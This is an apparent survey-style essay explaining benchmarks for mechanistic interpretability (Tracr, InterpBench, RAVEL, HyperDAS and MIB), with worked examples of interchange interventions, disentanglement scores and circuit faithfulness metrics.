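In a compiled model, each variable has its own dimensions and most of the weights are zero, which is rare in trained networks. Trained networks often store more features than they have dimensions, which forces the features to overlap. This is called superposition. Attention in a compiled model is also all-or-nothing, whereas circuits in real language models often make some next words slightly more or less likely. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), Tracr assumes MLP biases, absolute positions and no normalisation, and current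 language models do not meet these assumptions.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more natural by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but its activations no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was only about 0.8. The original model used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number. Even this small amount of training changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described the model exactly.

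### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train an ordinary transformer from scratch and penalise it whenever it departs from a chosen circuit. They build on interchange intervention training (IIT), a method by Geiger and others that makes activation patching part of training.

Let *H* be the compiled model and *N* the new network. The researchers assign each component *V* of *H* to a matching part of *N*, written Π(*V*). They then take two inputs, *b* and *s*, and run both models on *b*, with the matching parts set to the values they take on *s*. If *N* follows the circuit, the two outputs should agree. Writing *N*<sub>*V*←*s*</sub>(*b*) for the output after such a patch, and ℓ for the difference between two outputs, the loss is

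$$\mathcal L_{\text{IIT}}=\ell\big(H_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\;N_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

The IIT loss never tests the parts of *N* that have no counterpart in *H*. Suppose *H* computes *V* = 3*x* and outputs *V* + 2, while *N* has three components, *A* = 3*x*, *B* = *x* and *C* = −*x*, and outputs *A* + *B* + *C* + 2. Only *A* has a counterpart in *H*. If *b* is 1 and *s* is 5, patching *A* gives 17 in both models, so the IIT loss is zero. But patching *B*, which is supposed to have no role, changes *N*'s output from 5 to 9.

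Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss, which patches a component *U* outside the circuit and penalises any departure from the correct answer *y<sub>b</sub>*. A behaviour loss does the same for the network without any patching:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{strict}}=\ell\big(y_b,\;N_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{behaviour}}=\ell\big(y_b,\;N(b)\big).$$

The combination is called strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). In the 16 main models, patching a component outside the circuit changed at most 9 per cent of the outputs, and usually none. In networks trained with plain IIT, some components outside the circuit had large effects.

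InterpBench has 86 models. Gupta and colleagues trained 85 of them to follow Tracr circuits, using 59 programs from TracrBench and 26 that they wrote with the help of GPT-4. The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, usually more than the programs need, so some heads fall outside the circuit.

The remaining model performs indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" with "Mary". Its circuit simplifies one that researchers had found in GPT-2 small, an early language model. One head detects the repeated name, a second passes this information on, and a third favours the names that weren't repeated.

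Researchers had often scored circuit-finding methods against the original GPT-2 circuit, but nobody knows whether that circuit is complete. It doesn't include GPT-2's first MLP, yet when Gupta and colleagues patched that MLP, 99.9 per cent of the answers changed.

### How natural and how exact the trained models are

To check how realistic their networks were, Gupta and colleagues compared them with transformers trained normally on the same tasks. On one task, they measured how much the weight distributions differed. On five tasks, they also ran a circuit-finding method at various thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with average activations, and recorded the remaining accuracy. The last column shows how closely these accuracies tracked those of the normally trained network.

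| Model | Difference in weights (0 = identical) | Correlation of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

SIIT networks are much closer to normal ones than compiled models are. IIT networks score slightly better than SIIT networks, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support any claim. A network can evidently score as natural on these measures without following its circuit. The normal networks in this comparison are also small transformers trained on toy tasks, which may have little in common with a large language model.

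The circuits may also be less exact than they first seem. The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant. Patching in activations from another input preserves this constant, but replacing the activations with zeros removes it. In the network that computes the difference between the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed 75 per cent of the outputs.

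Replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations also caused problems. The network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens produced no outputs within 0.05 of the correct value, and a network that only has to copy its input was right 63 per cent of the time. Gupta and colleagues explain that so many replacements can push the activations outside their normal range. Researchers often test proposed circuits this way, so a method that found exactly the right circuit could still get a poor score.

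For these 16 models, the training had patched only one outside component at a time. For the other 69 Tracr-based models, Gupta and colleagues patched a random selection of them at once, so that components couldn't learn to take over from each other. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested circuits from ten of those 69 models by replacing the activations of all other components with activations from other inputs. The circuits reproduced at least 97 per cent of the answers, but the team also found that standard faithfulness scores could still rank a worse circuit higher.

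### Which circuit finders did best

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and deleting those that make little difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to simultaneously estimate the effect of patching each connection. A variant of EAP averages the gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that keeps as few parts as possible, and they applied it to whole components and to the connections between them.

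They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection outside it. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. The middle column is the chance that ACDC's score on one randomly chosen task is higher than the other method's score on another, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Rival method | Chance that ACDC scores higher | *p*-value |
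|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |

(Gupta and colleagues name an unpaired statistical test, but with 16 tasks that test would give a *p*-value of about 0.7 for the last row. The figures fit a paired test, which compares the methods task by task.)

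ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and the component version of subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not found a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. ACDC's lead over the connection version of subnetwork probing is small, and a *p*-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when there are ten pairs of methods to compare. ACDC also did worse than every method except plain EAP on one task, deciding whether a word has an odd or even number of letters.

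### Whether the results carry over

The main objection to these benchmarks is that success on a small model with one clean circuit may not carry over to a large trained model. InterpBench's circuits are small. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled the components of 84 of them and counted 163, an average of fewer than two per circuit. Many of the tasks, such as taking the cosine of each number, don't require information to move between positions.

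The training method may also favour easy tasks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to extend InterpBench with 30 more TracrBench programs. In 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile, leaving eight usable models.

Gupta and colleagues accept that their models are very small and that results on them may not carry over. But they argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in these models won't give faithful results on the largest language models. Thurnherr and Scheurer make a similar argument for compiled models, which they recommend for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues also call such tests a minimum bar.

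This reply holds only if the built models are easier in every way that matters to the method. Lindner and colleagues point out that a method might rely on some property of real models that compiled ones lack. EAP's poor result may be an example. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every patching test was passed. A method that relies on gradients would then do badly because of how the networks were made. The variant that averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does, did much better. This fits the explanation, since Integrated Gradients was designed for cases where the gradient is close to zero at the input. EAP has known problems on ordinary models too, so its failure here is a reason to investigate, but a researcher would need to show that the cause of the failure is also present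 in language models before rejecting it for them.

Khan and colleagues offer some evidence on whether success carries over to normally trained models. They asked language-model agents to work out what each component in the 84 circuits does by running their own experiments. The best agent chose the correct role from five options for 79 per cent of the components, and another agent correctly described 83 per cent of the tasks. The same procedure worked fairly well on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a normally trained language model, where one agent correctly explained 8 of 10 components. However, this is only one circuit, and the correct answers came from an earlier human analysis. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that agents may remember published findings about natural circuits, and they used InterpBench to try to avoid this risk.

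Other researchers have since built more models with known circuits. *MIB* (2025) describes an InterpBench-style model for indirect object identification, with the same number of layers and heads as the one in InterpBench. Training it took 70 hours on one high-end processor, and researchers can use it to count how many of the connections a method selects are correct. *A CPU Inside an LLM* describes a way to compile exact circuits directly into the weights of pretrained language models. A circuit-finding method would then have to search a real network, although the circuit would still be hand-built.

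All these models are better suited to testing claims about circuits than claims about features. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on InterpBench, because a network that performs a single task has too few features for superposition to appear.

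## Separating the attributes of an entity: the RAVEL benchmark

To test claims about features, researchers need a model that stores many concepts at once. *RAVEL* ("Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models"; Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests interpretability methods on Llama2-7B, a language model that nobody built or trained to follow a known circuit. The model has learned that Paris is in Europe and that people there speak French. The benchmark tests whether a method can find a feature inside the model that controls which continent the model assigns to Paris but not which language.

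Nobody knows where the model stores these two facts or whether it stores them separately, so RAVEL scores a method by how the model's answers change when an experimenter swaps the feature the method proposes.

### Entities, attributes and prompts

The dataset covers five types of entity, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
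|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

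Huang and colleagues chose attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, and its time zone is a good clue to its country. Latitude and longitude are mostly unrelated, but both are numbers.

Some prompts end where an attribute should come next, either in a sentence such as "Paris is in the continent of" or in a half-finished data record. Others only mention the entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city", and most of these come from Wikipedia.

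RAVEL divides its data into training and test sets in two ways. In the Entity setting, the test set contains cities or laureates that are not in the training set, but uses the same templates. In the Context setting, it contains the same entities but uses new templates.

If the model doesn't know that Tokyo is in Asia, a method's failure to change its answer from "Europe" to "Asia" is weak evidence against the method. Huang and colleagues therefore kept the 2,800 entities and the prompt templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate. Its average accuracy on these is between 94.3 and 97.1 per cent, depending on the entity type.

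### Swapping one feature

The test is activation patching applied to a feature instead of a whole component. Let *x* be a prompt about Paris, *x*′ a prompt about Tokyo and *F* the proposed feature. The interchange intervention is

$$\text{II}(M,F,x,x')=\tau\Big(M_{F\leftarrow \text{GetFeature}(M(x'),\,F)}(x)\Big).$$

The experimenter runs the model *M* on the Tokyo prompt and records the value of *F*, then runs *M* on the Paris prompt with *F* fixed at that value. *τ* is the token *M* predicts in the second run.

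Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of (−1, 2) for Paris and (6, 3) for Tokyo, and a method proposes that the direction (0.6, 0.8) holds the continent. Along this direction, Paris has a value of 1 and Tokyo a value of 6. To swap the feature, the experimenter adds the difference of 5 in that direction:

$$(-1,\,2)+5\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(2,\,6).$$

The value for Paris along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), is 2 both before and after the swap. If that direction encodes the language, the model should now answer "Asia" for the continent and still answer "French" for the language. Swapping only the first unit would give (6, 2), which lowers the language value from 2 to −3.6, near Tokyo's −3, so both the continent and the language would change.

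RAVEL measures these two effects separately. For an attribute *A*, let *A<sub>E</sub>* be its value for the first entity and *A<sub>E′</sub>* its value for the second. The Cause score is how often the swap changes the target attribute to the second entity's value, and the Iso score is how often the other attributes keep their original values:

$$\text{Cause}=\Pr\big[\text{II}(M,F,x,x')=A_{E'}\big],\qquad \text{Iso}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\Pr\big[\text{II}(M,F,x^*,x')=A^*_E\big].$$

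Here *n* is the number of attributes, and *x*\* is a prompt that asks for the attribute *A*\*. The Disentangle score is the average of Cause and Iso.

For the continent feature, the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" counts towards Cause, and after the swap the model has to answer "Asia", the second city's continent. The prompt "People in Paris speak" counts towards Iso, and the model still has to answer "French". If the swap produces the second city's continent in 70 per cent of tests and the other five attributes stay the same in 90 per cent, the Disentangle score is 80.

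### How each method proposes a feature

Huang and colleagues applied every method to the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, where Llama2-7B has 4,096 activations per layer. Each method has to provide a featurizer for those activations and identify which of the resulting features hold the attribute.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Because PCA uses no labels, a linear classifier then selects the components that best predict the attribute. For each entity type, Huang and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 units on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, and again used a classifier to choose among the units. The autoencoder has an added disadvantage because its swapped features must be converted back into activations, and any error in that conversion changes what the model computes, even if the right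 features were chosen.

The adversarial probe, RLAP, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute while searching for the small set of directions whose removal hurts that classifier most. It treats those directions as the feature. None of these three methods uses a swap during training, so each relies on a correlation between the activations and the attribute.

Differential binary masking (DBM) trains on swaps. For each unit, it learns a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the unit to replace, and it gradually forces these numbers towards 0 or 1. The training rewards masks that produce the second entity's answer and penalises large masks. But DBM can only select whole units, so it cannot isolate the continent if it lies along a direction across two units, such as (0.6, 0.8).

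Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns directions instead. It starts with *k* random perpendicular directions of length 1, stored as the rows of a matrix *W*. If *h* and *h*′ are the activations for the two prompts, the swap replaces *h* with

$$h+W^{\top}W(h'-h).$$

The model then finishes its run and predicts a token. A cross-entropy loss, CE, is large when the model gives the desired token a low probability:

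$$\mathcal L_{\text{Cause}}=\text{CE}\big(\text{II}(M,F,x,x'),\,A_{E'}\big).$$

Gradient descent adjusts only *W* and leaves the model's weights fixed. After training on many pairs of entities, *W* should contain directions whose values determine the attribute. However, this loss does not penalize DAS for also swapping the language.

Huang and colleagues' own contribution, multi-task DAS, adds the missing penalty. It also swaps the feature in prompts about the other attributes and trains *W* to preserve the answers:

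$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{Cause}}+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\text{CE}\big(\text{II}(M,F,x^*,x'),\,A^*_E\big).$$

The RAVEL paper also adds the same extra loss to binary masking. The table shows the Disentangle scores, averaged over the five entity types. "Full replacement" swaps all 4,096 activations, regardless of the target attribute.

| Method | Trained on | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
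| Full replacement | nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | activations | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary mask | swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task binary mask | swaps, both goals | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | swaps, both goals | 60.1 | 65.6 |

### What doing nothing would score

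The table doesn't include a method that swaps nothing, but the definitions imply that it would score about 48, averaging Cause and Iso. The model would keep giving its ordinary answers, so Cause would be close to 0 as long as the two entities have different values, and Iso would equal the model's ordinary accuracy of about 95 per cent.

Perfectly swapping all of Paris's attributes for Tokyo's would score about the same, since Cause would be near 100 and Iso near 0. Full replacement falls short of a perfect swap, probably because later layers can still get information about Paris from other tokens.

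In some of Huang and colleagues' detailed results, the method did almost nothing. For laureates' birth years in the Entity setting, the binary mask had an Iso of 98.6 and a Cause of 0.3, for an average of 49.5. Multi-task DAS, the winning method, got the same average on unfamiliar verbs, with an Iso of 90.2 and a Cause of 8.8, which means it rarely changed the intended attribute.

The sparse autoencoder's score of 48.6 in the main table is therefore about what a user would get by leaving the model unchanged, so it doesn't indicate partial success. The adversarial probe also scores near this baseline, as does the plain binary mask in the Context setting, and PCA scores below it. Only the DAS methods score well above 48. Each figure comes from a single run, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

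An average near 50 can also hide opposite failures. Plain DAS scored 51.8 on verbs in the Entity setting, with Cause and Iso both just above 50. But its feature for the definition did almost nothing, with a Cause of 12.0 and an Iso of 90.3, while its feature for the past tense changed nearly everything, with a Cause of 92.0 and an Iso of 11.9.

Cities give a clearer picture of what the methods can do. These are the separate scores for cities in the Entity setting:

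| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 |
| Binary mask | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 |
| Multi-task binary mask | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| Multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

Plain DAS is the best at changing the target attribute. Multi-task DAS changes it less reliably but preserves the other attributes better. The continent feature found by multi-task DAS produced the right new continent in 69.2 per cent of tests and preserved the other attributes in 92.1 per cent. For cities, then, the method can partly separate one attribute from the others.

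The Entity setting is harder for attributes that have many possible values. Linear probes on layer 7 predicted almost every attribute perfectly for entities seen in training. For unseen entities, they got the continent right 96 per cent of the time, but a laureate's birth year only 1 per cent. Multi-task DAS's Cause score for a laureate's country of birth also fell, from 72.8 for laureates seen in training to 28.0 for new ones. A feature that works only for laureates seen in training may reflect their names more than a general way the model stores countries.

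### Attributes that would not separate

Country and language were hard to separate, and so were latitude and longitude. Swapping the feature DAS learned for one attribute in either pair also changed the other attribute, and the extra loss in multi-task DAS didn't fully prevent this. Language and continent could be separated. Under plain DAS, continent and time zone were entangled with nearly every other attribute. For example, swapping the continent feature changed the time zone 62 per cent of the time, partly because many time zone names, such as "Asia/Shanghai", begin with the continent.

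A low score can therefore result from the model itself. If Llama2-7B computes a city's language from its country, changing an accurate country feature should also change the language, and RAVEL would count this as an error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score may be impossible, and they treat inseparable pairs of attributes as a finding about the model. As evidence, they report that all five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs. But those methods used the same data and the same position in the text, and all of them looked for units or linear directions, so a non-linear method might still separate the pairs.

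Separation also improved with depth. In the early layers, multi-task DAS found country features that didn't work for new cities. Cause was fairly high from layer 8 onward, and Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the combined score peaked.

### Training on the test criterion

Multi-task DAS unsurprisingly ranks first, because it minimises a loss made of the two things that RAVEL measures. Several of the inventors of DAS also built the benchmark. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that more supervision gave better results. The test uses new entities or templates, so the method can't score well by memorising them. The result is good evidence that a direction with the required effects exists, but weaker evidence that DAS is the better tool for someone who doesn't yet know which concepts to look for, which is the situation sparse autoencoders are meant for.

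The comparison was also unfair to the autoencoder because a classifier chose its units by correlation, while DAS could choose its directions by their effects. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) removed this difference by training a binary mask on swaps to select features for the autoencoders, the raw neurons and DAS.

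Their test was small, with 40 cities that had one-token names and only two attributes, country and continent. They compared four published autoencoders. In layer 1, with the country as the target, DAS scored 94 and neurons scored 71. An autoencoder from OpenAI scored 73, and the other three scored between 43 and 59. Only the OpenAI autoencoder did about as well as neurons across the layers.

Part of the problem is that some autoencoders rebuild the activations poorly. When Chaudhary and Geiger passed activations through OpenAI's autoencoder in layer 1 without swapping anything, GPT-2 still got about 95 per cent of the facts right, but with one of the other autoencoders it got almost none right.

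Matching the neurons may not be much of an achievement either. For each target, Chaudhary and Geiger made 1,600 swaps, pairing each of the 40 cities with every city, including itself. Many pairs must share a continent, and for those the continent counts as correct whether or not the swap transfers it. In layer 1, the neuron mask replaced 89 per cent of the neurons when the target was the country and 12 per cent when it was the continent. In both cases the country was correct at least 96 per cent of the time and the continent a little under half the time. If nearly half the pairs share a continent, replacing every neuron in the first case and none in the second would give much the same numbers, so a score of about 72 may represent no separation of country from continent.

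This can't explain the score for DAS, because DAS got both attributes right more than 90 per cent of the time. But the same 40 cities appeared in training and testing, so the result doesn't show that its features work for new cities. Two later benchmarks, MIB and SAEBench, reuse RAVEL's data with newer models and autoencoders.

### A swap that works for the wrong reason

DAS searches thousands of dimensions for any direction that produces the desired answer, and it might succeed with a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the hidden activations are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

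$$y=0\times h_1+2\times h_2+1\times h_3=x.$$

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first also contains the input, but the output does not depend on this unit, so it is called disconnected. The second is always zero, although changing it would change the output, so it is called dormant.

Now we swap the value along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what input 5 produces. The swap would work for any pair of inputs, even though it never changes the unit that carries the signal. It works because the disconnected unit differs between the runs, and swapping along this direction uses that difference to change the dormant unit, which affects the output.

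The same thing can happen inside a transformer's MLP. Let *d* be a disconnected direction, *q* a dormant one and *W*<sub>out</sub> the weights that turn the MLP's hidden activations into its output. A swap along (*d* + *q*)/√2 gives

$$W_{\text{out}}h_{\text{patched}}=W_{\text{out}}h+\tfrac12\,\big(d\cdot(h'-h)\big)\,W_{\text{out}}\,q .$$

The transfer works only with both directions, because *d* supplies the difference and *q* gives it an effect. Disconnected directions are common. In GPT-2 small, each MLP compresses 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer can't affect the MLP's output.

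Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in the indirect object task, where GPT-2 small has to answer with the name that isn't repeated. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which of the two names came first, once in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant and once in the residual stream. They then split each direction into a part that the following weights map to zero and the remaining part, called the row-space part. If an effect disappears when they use only the row-space part, they suspect an illusion.

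The middle column below shows how much the model's preference for the right name fell, as a percentage of its original strength. A value above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. The last column gives the share of answers that changed to the wrong name.

| Part swapped | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
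| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing one direction within the MLP layer removed almost half of the preference for the right name, even though replacing the whole layer didn't weaken it. Most of this effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the model's output. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test.

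Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that these results are facts about how the network represents information, and that the row-space test can reject a direction everyone accepts. Their example is the third unit of the toy network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the row-space part of this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping along that part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

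The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, but that calculation uses (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter. After rescaling, the swap moves the output all the way to 5, and the third unit passes. But the test still doesn't work in the toy network. The output there responds to only one direction, so the row-space part of the "illusory" direction points the same way and also passes. GPT-2's MLP output has 768 dimensions, so the test is better able to distinguish directions there.

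The reply is stronger on the experiments. Wu and colleagues argue that a direction that changes 4 per cent of the answers is a failed search, and that it would not have misled anyone using the standard accuracy measure. They point out that the preference measure can fall by half without changing any answers, for instance when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three partial effects of this size could together change the answer. A further experiment, on factual recall, trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably expect such a direction to work only for that pair.

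RAVEL avoids some of these problems. It counts changed answers, tests on new entities or templates, and makes its swaps in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the illusion. Testing on new data isn't a complete safeguard, though, because the misleading direction in the toy network works for every input. Taking each swapped value from a real run doesn't solve the problem either, because the swap can still produce activations that no input would. In the toy network these are (3, 2, 1), although the second hidden unit is always zero in normal use. A high RAVEL score shows that a feature can control the answer, but not that the model normally uses that feature to produce it.

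### HyperDAS and the shortcuts it learned

The worry grows as the search becomes more powerful. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second transformer to choose both the directions and the tokens at which to swap them. It reads a description, such as "the country of a city", along with the target model's activations on both prompts. It then matches tokens in one prompt with tokens in the other and produces a vector *v*, which adapts a shared set of directions *R*′ to the requested concept:

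$$R=R'\Big(I-2\,\frac{vv^{\top}}{v^{\top}v}\Big).$$

The bracket is a reflection, so the directions stay perpendicular. Sun and colleagues used 128 of them, in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS raised the average Disentangle score to 84.7, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. For cities, Cause rose from 55.8 to 70.8 and Iso from 77.9 to 93.9. Training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation. The test prompts were new, but most of the entities had appeared in training, so the test was closer to RAVEL's Context setting than to its Entity setting.

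An early version of HyperDAS could get a full Iso score without separating the attributes. When the instruction was to swap the latitude of Vienna but the prompt asked for its country, HyperDAS had learned to detect the mismatch and swap nothing, which left the country unchanged. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the part of the prompt that names the attribute.

The choice of tokens caused another problem. HyperDAS can blend activations from several tokens during training, but in the final test it has to match single tokens one to one. Three versions, trained with different penalties for spreading a swap over many tokens, all scored about 94 on occupations when blending was allowed, but two of them failed under the one-to-one rule. Sun and colleagues describe the blended swaps under the strongest penalty as closer to steering the model than to interpreting it.

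The successful version still behaves oddly in some cases. In layer 29, it often made its swap at punctuation marks in data-record prompts, where nobody had previously found attributes. It also tended to read a city's attribute at the last token of one name and write it at the second-to-last token of the other. Sun and colleagues say that if a method has located a concept, it should read and write in the same place. When they trained a version to treat both prompts alike, its average score fell to 76.9, barely above multi-task DAS. Most of the drop came from verbs, while the score for cities rose slightly.

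They also trained this symmetric version on all five entity types at once. It scored 54.8, with Iso above 94 for every type and Cause between 2.0 and 21.6, so it had learned to leave the model's output unchanged for most prompts.

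## Comparing circuit and variable finders: the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

By 2025, researchers had many ways to find circuits and features but few comparable results, because each team chose its own models, prompts and measure of success. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues standardized these choices to test every method the same way. The benchmark has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find a causal variable inside an activation, as DAS does in RAVEL.

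### Tasks, models and hidden test sets

Both tracks use four tasks:

- Indirect object identification, the name-completion task also used in InterpBench.
- Arithmetic, in which it adds or subtracts two numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer. The prompt states that a box is brown, asks what colour a box is and lists four lettered colours, so the model only has to find the right letter.
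- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions with four options each, divided into easy and hard ones.

Mueller and colleagues chose the indirect-object and arithmetic tasks because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the multiple-choice tasks because researchers had studied them less. The variable track also includes RAVEL's questions about cities' countries, continents and languages.

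The four language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, ranging from 117 million to 8 billion parameters. The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75 per cent of the answers right. The circuit track also includes the InterpBench-style model, whose circuit is known.

Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, so all methods are tested on the same swaps. Most tasks have a public and a private test set. Researchers must upload their circuits or featurizers to get a score on the private set. For the indirect object task, the private set uses names and objects that appear in neither the training data nor the public test set.

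The amount of data varies widely between tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competition on the benchmark, lists 34,400 training prompts for addition but only 110 for the multiple-choice questions. The private test set for those questions has 50 prompts, so small differences in scores on it mean little.

### Two scores for a circuit finder

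To score a circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual input. It then measures *m*, the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities, and *m* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual input's answer. Faithfulness compares the circuit 𝒞 with the full network 𝒩 and with the empty circuit ∅, in which every activation comes from the counterfactual run:

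$$f(\mathcal C)=\frac{m(\mathcal C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 higher than the other name and the empty circuit scores "Mary" 4 lower, so *m*(∅) is −4. A circuit that scores "Mary" 2 higher has a faithfulness of (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the model contains a head that makes the right name less likely, a circuit without that head might favour "Mary" by 6, which gives a faithfulness of 1.25. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M, a small language model, on one kind of ambiguous sentence. On another kind, a circuit in a Gemma model scored only 0.07.

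A circuit finder can produce circuits of many sizes, so the benchmark takes nine from each method, ranging from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the network's connections. Some methods keep whole components, while others keep single connections or only some of a component's dimensions. To put them on one scale, the benchmark counts

$$|\mathcal C|=\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal C}\frac{|N_u\cap N_{\mathcal C}|}{|N_u|},$$

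where (*u*, *v*) is a connection, *N<sub>u</sub>* is the set of dimensions in *u*'s output and *N*<sub>𝒞</sub> is the set of dimensions in the circuit. A circuit that keeps 192 of a head's 768 output dimensions therefore pays a quarter of the price for each of the head's connections. A method that keeps a whole component pays for all its outgoing connections.

Plotting faithfulness against the share *k* of connections kept gives a curve, from which the benchmark computes two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher values are better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best:

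$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(\mathcal C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1\big|1-f(\mathcal C_k)\big|\,dk .$$

In practice, a sum over the tested sizes approximates both areas. The following invented example uses four equally spaced sizes.

| | 25% kept | 50% | 75% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Method B | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

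Method B's CPR is (0.6 + 1.8 + 1.4 + 1.0)/4 = 1.2, and its CMD is (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0)/4 = 0.4. B wins on CPR but loses on CMD because its circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. If neither curve rose above 1, CMD would be 1 minus CPR, and both scores would always rank the methods in the same order.

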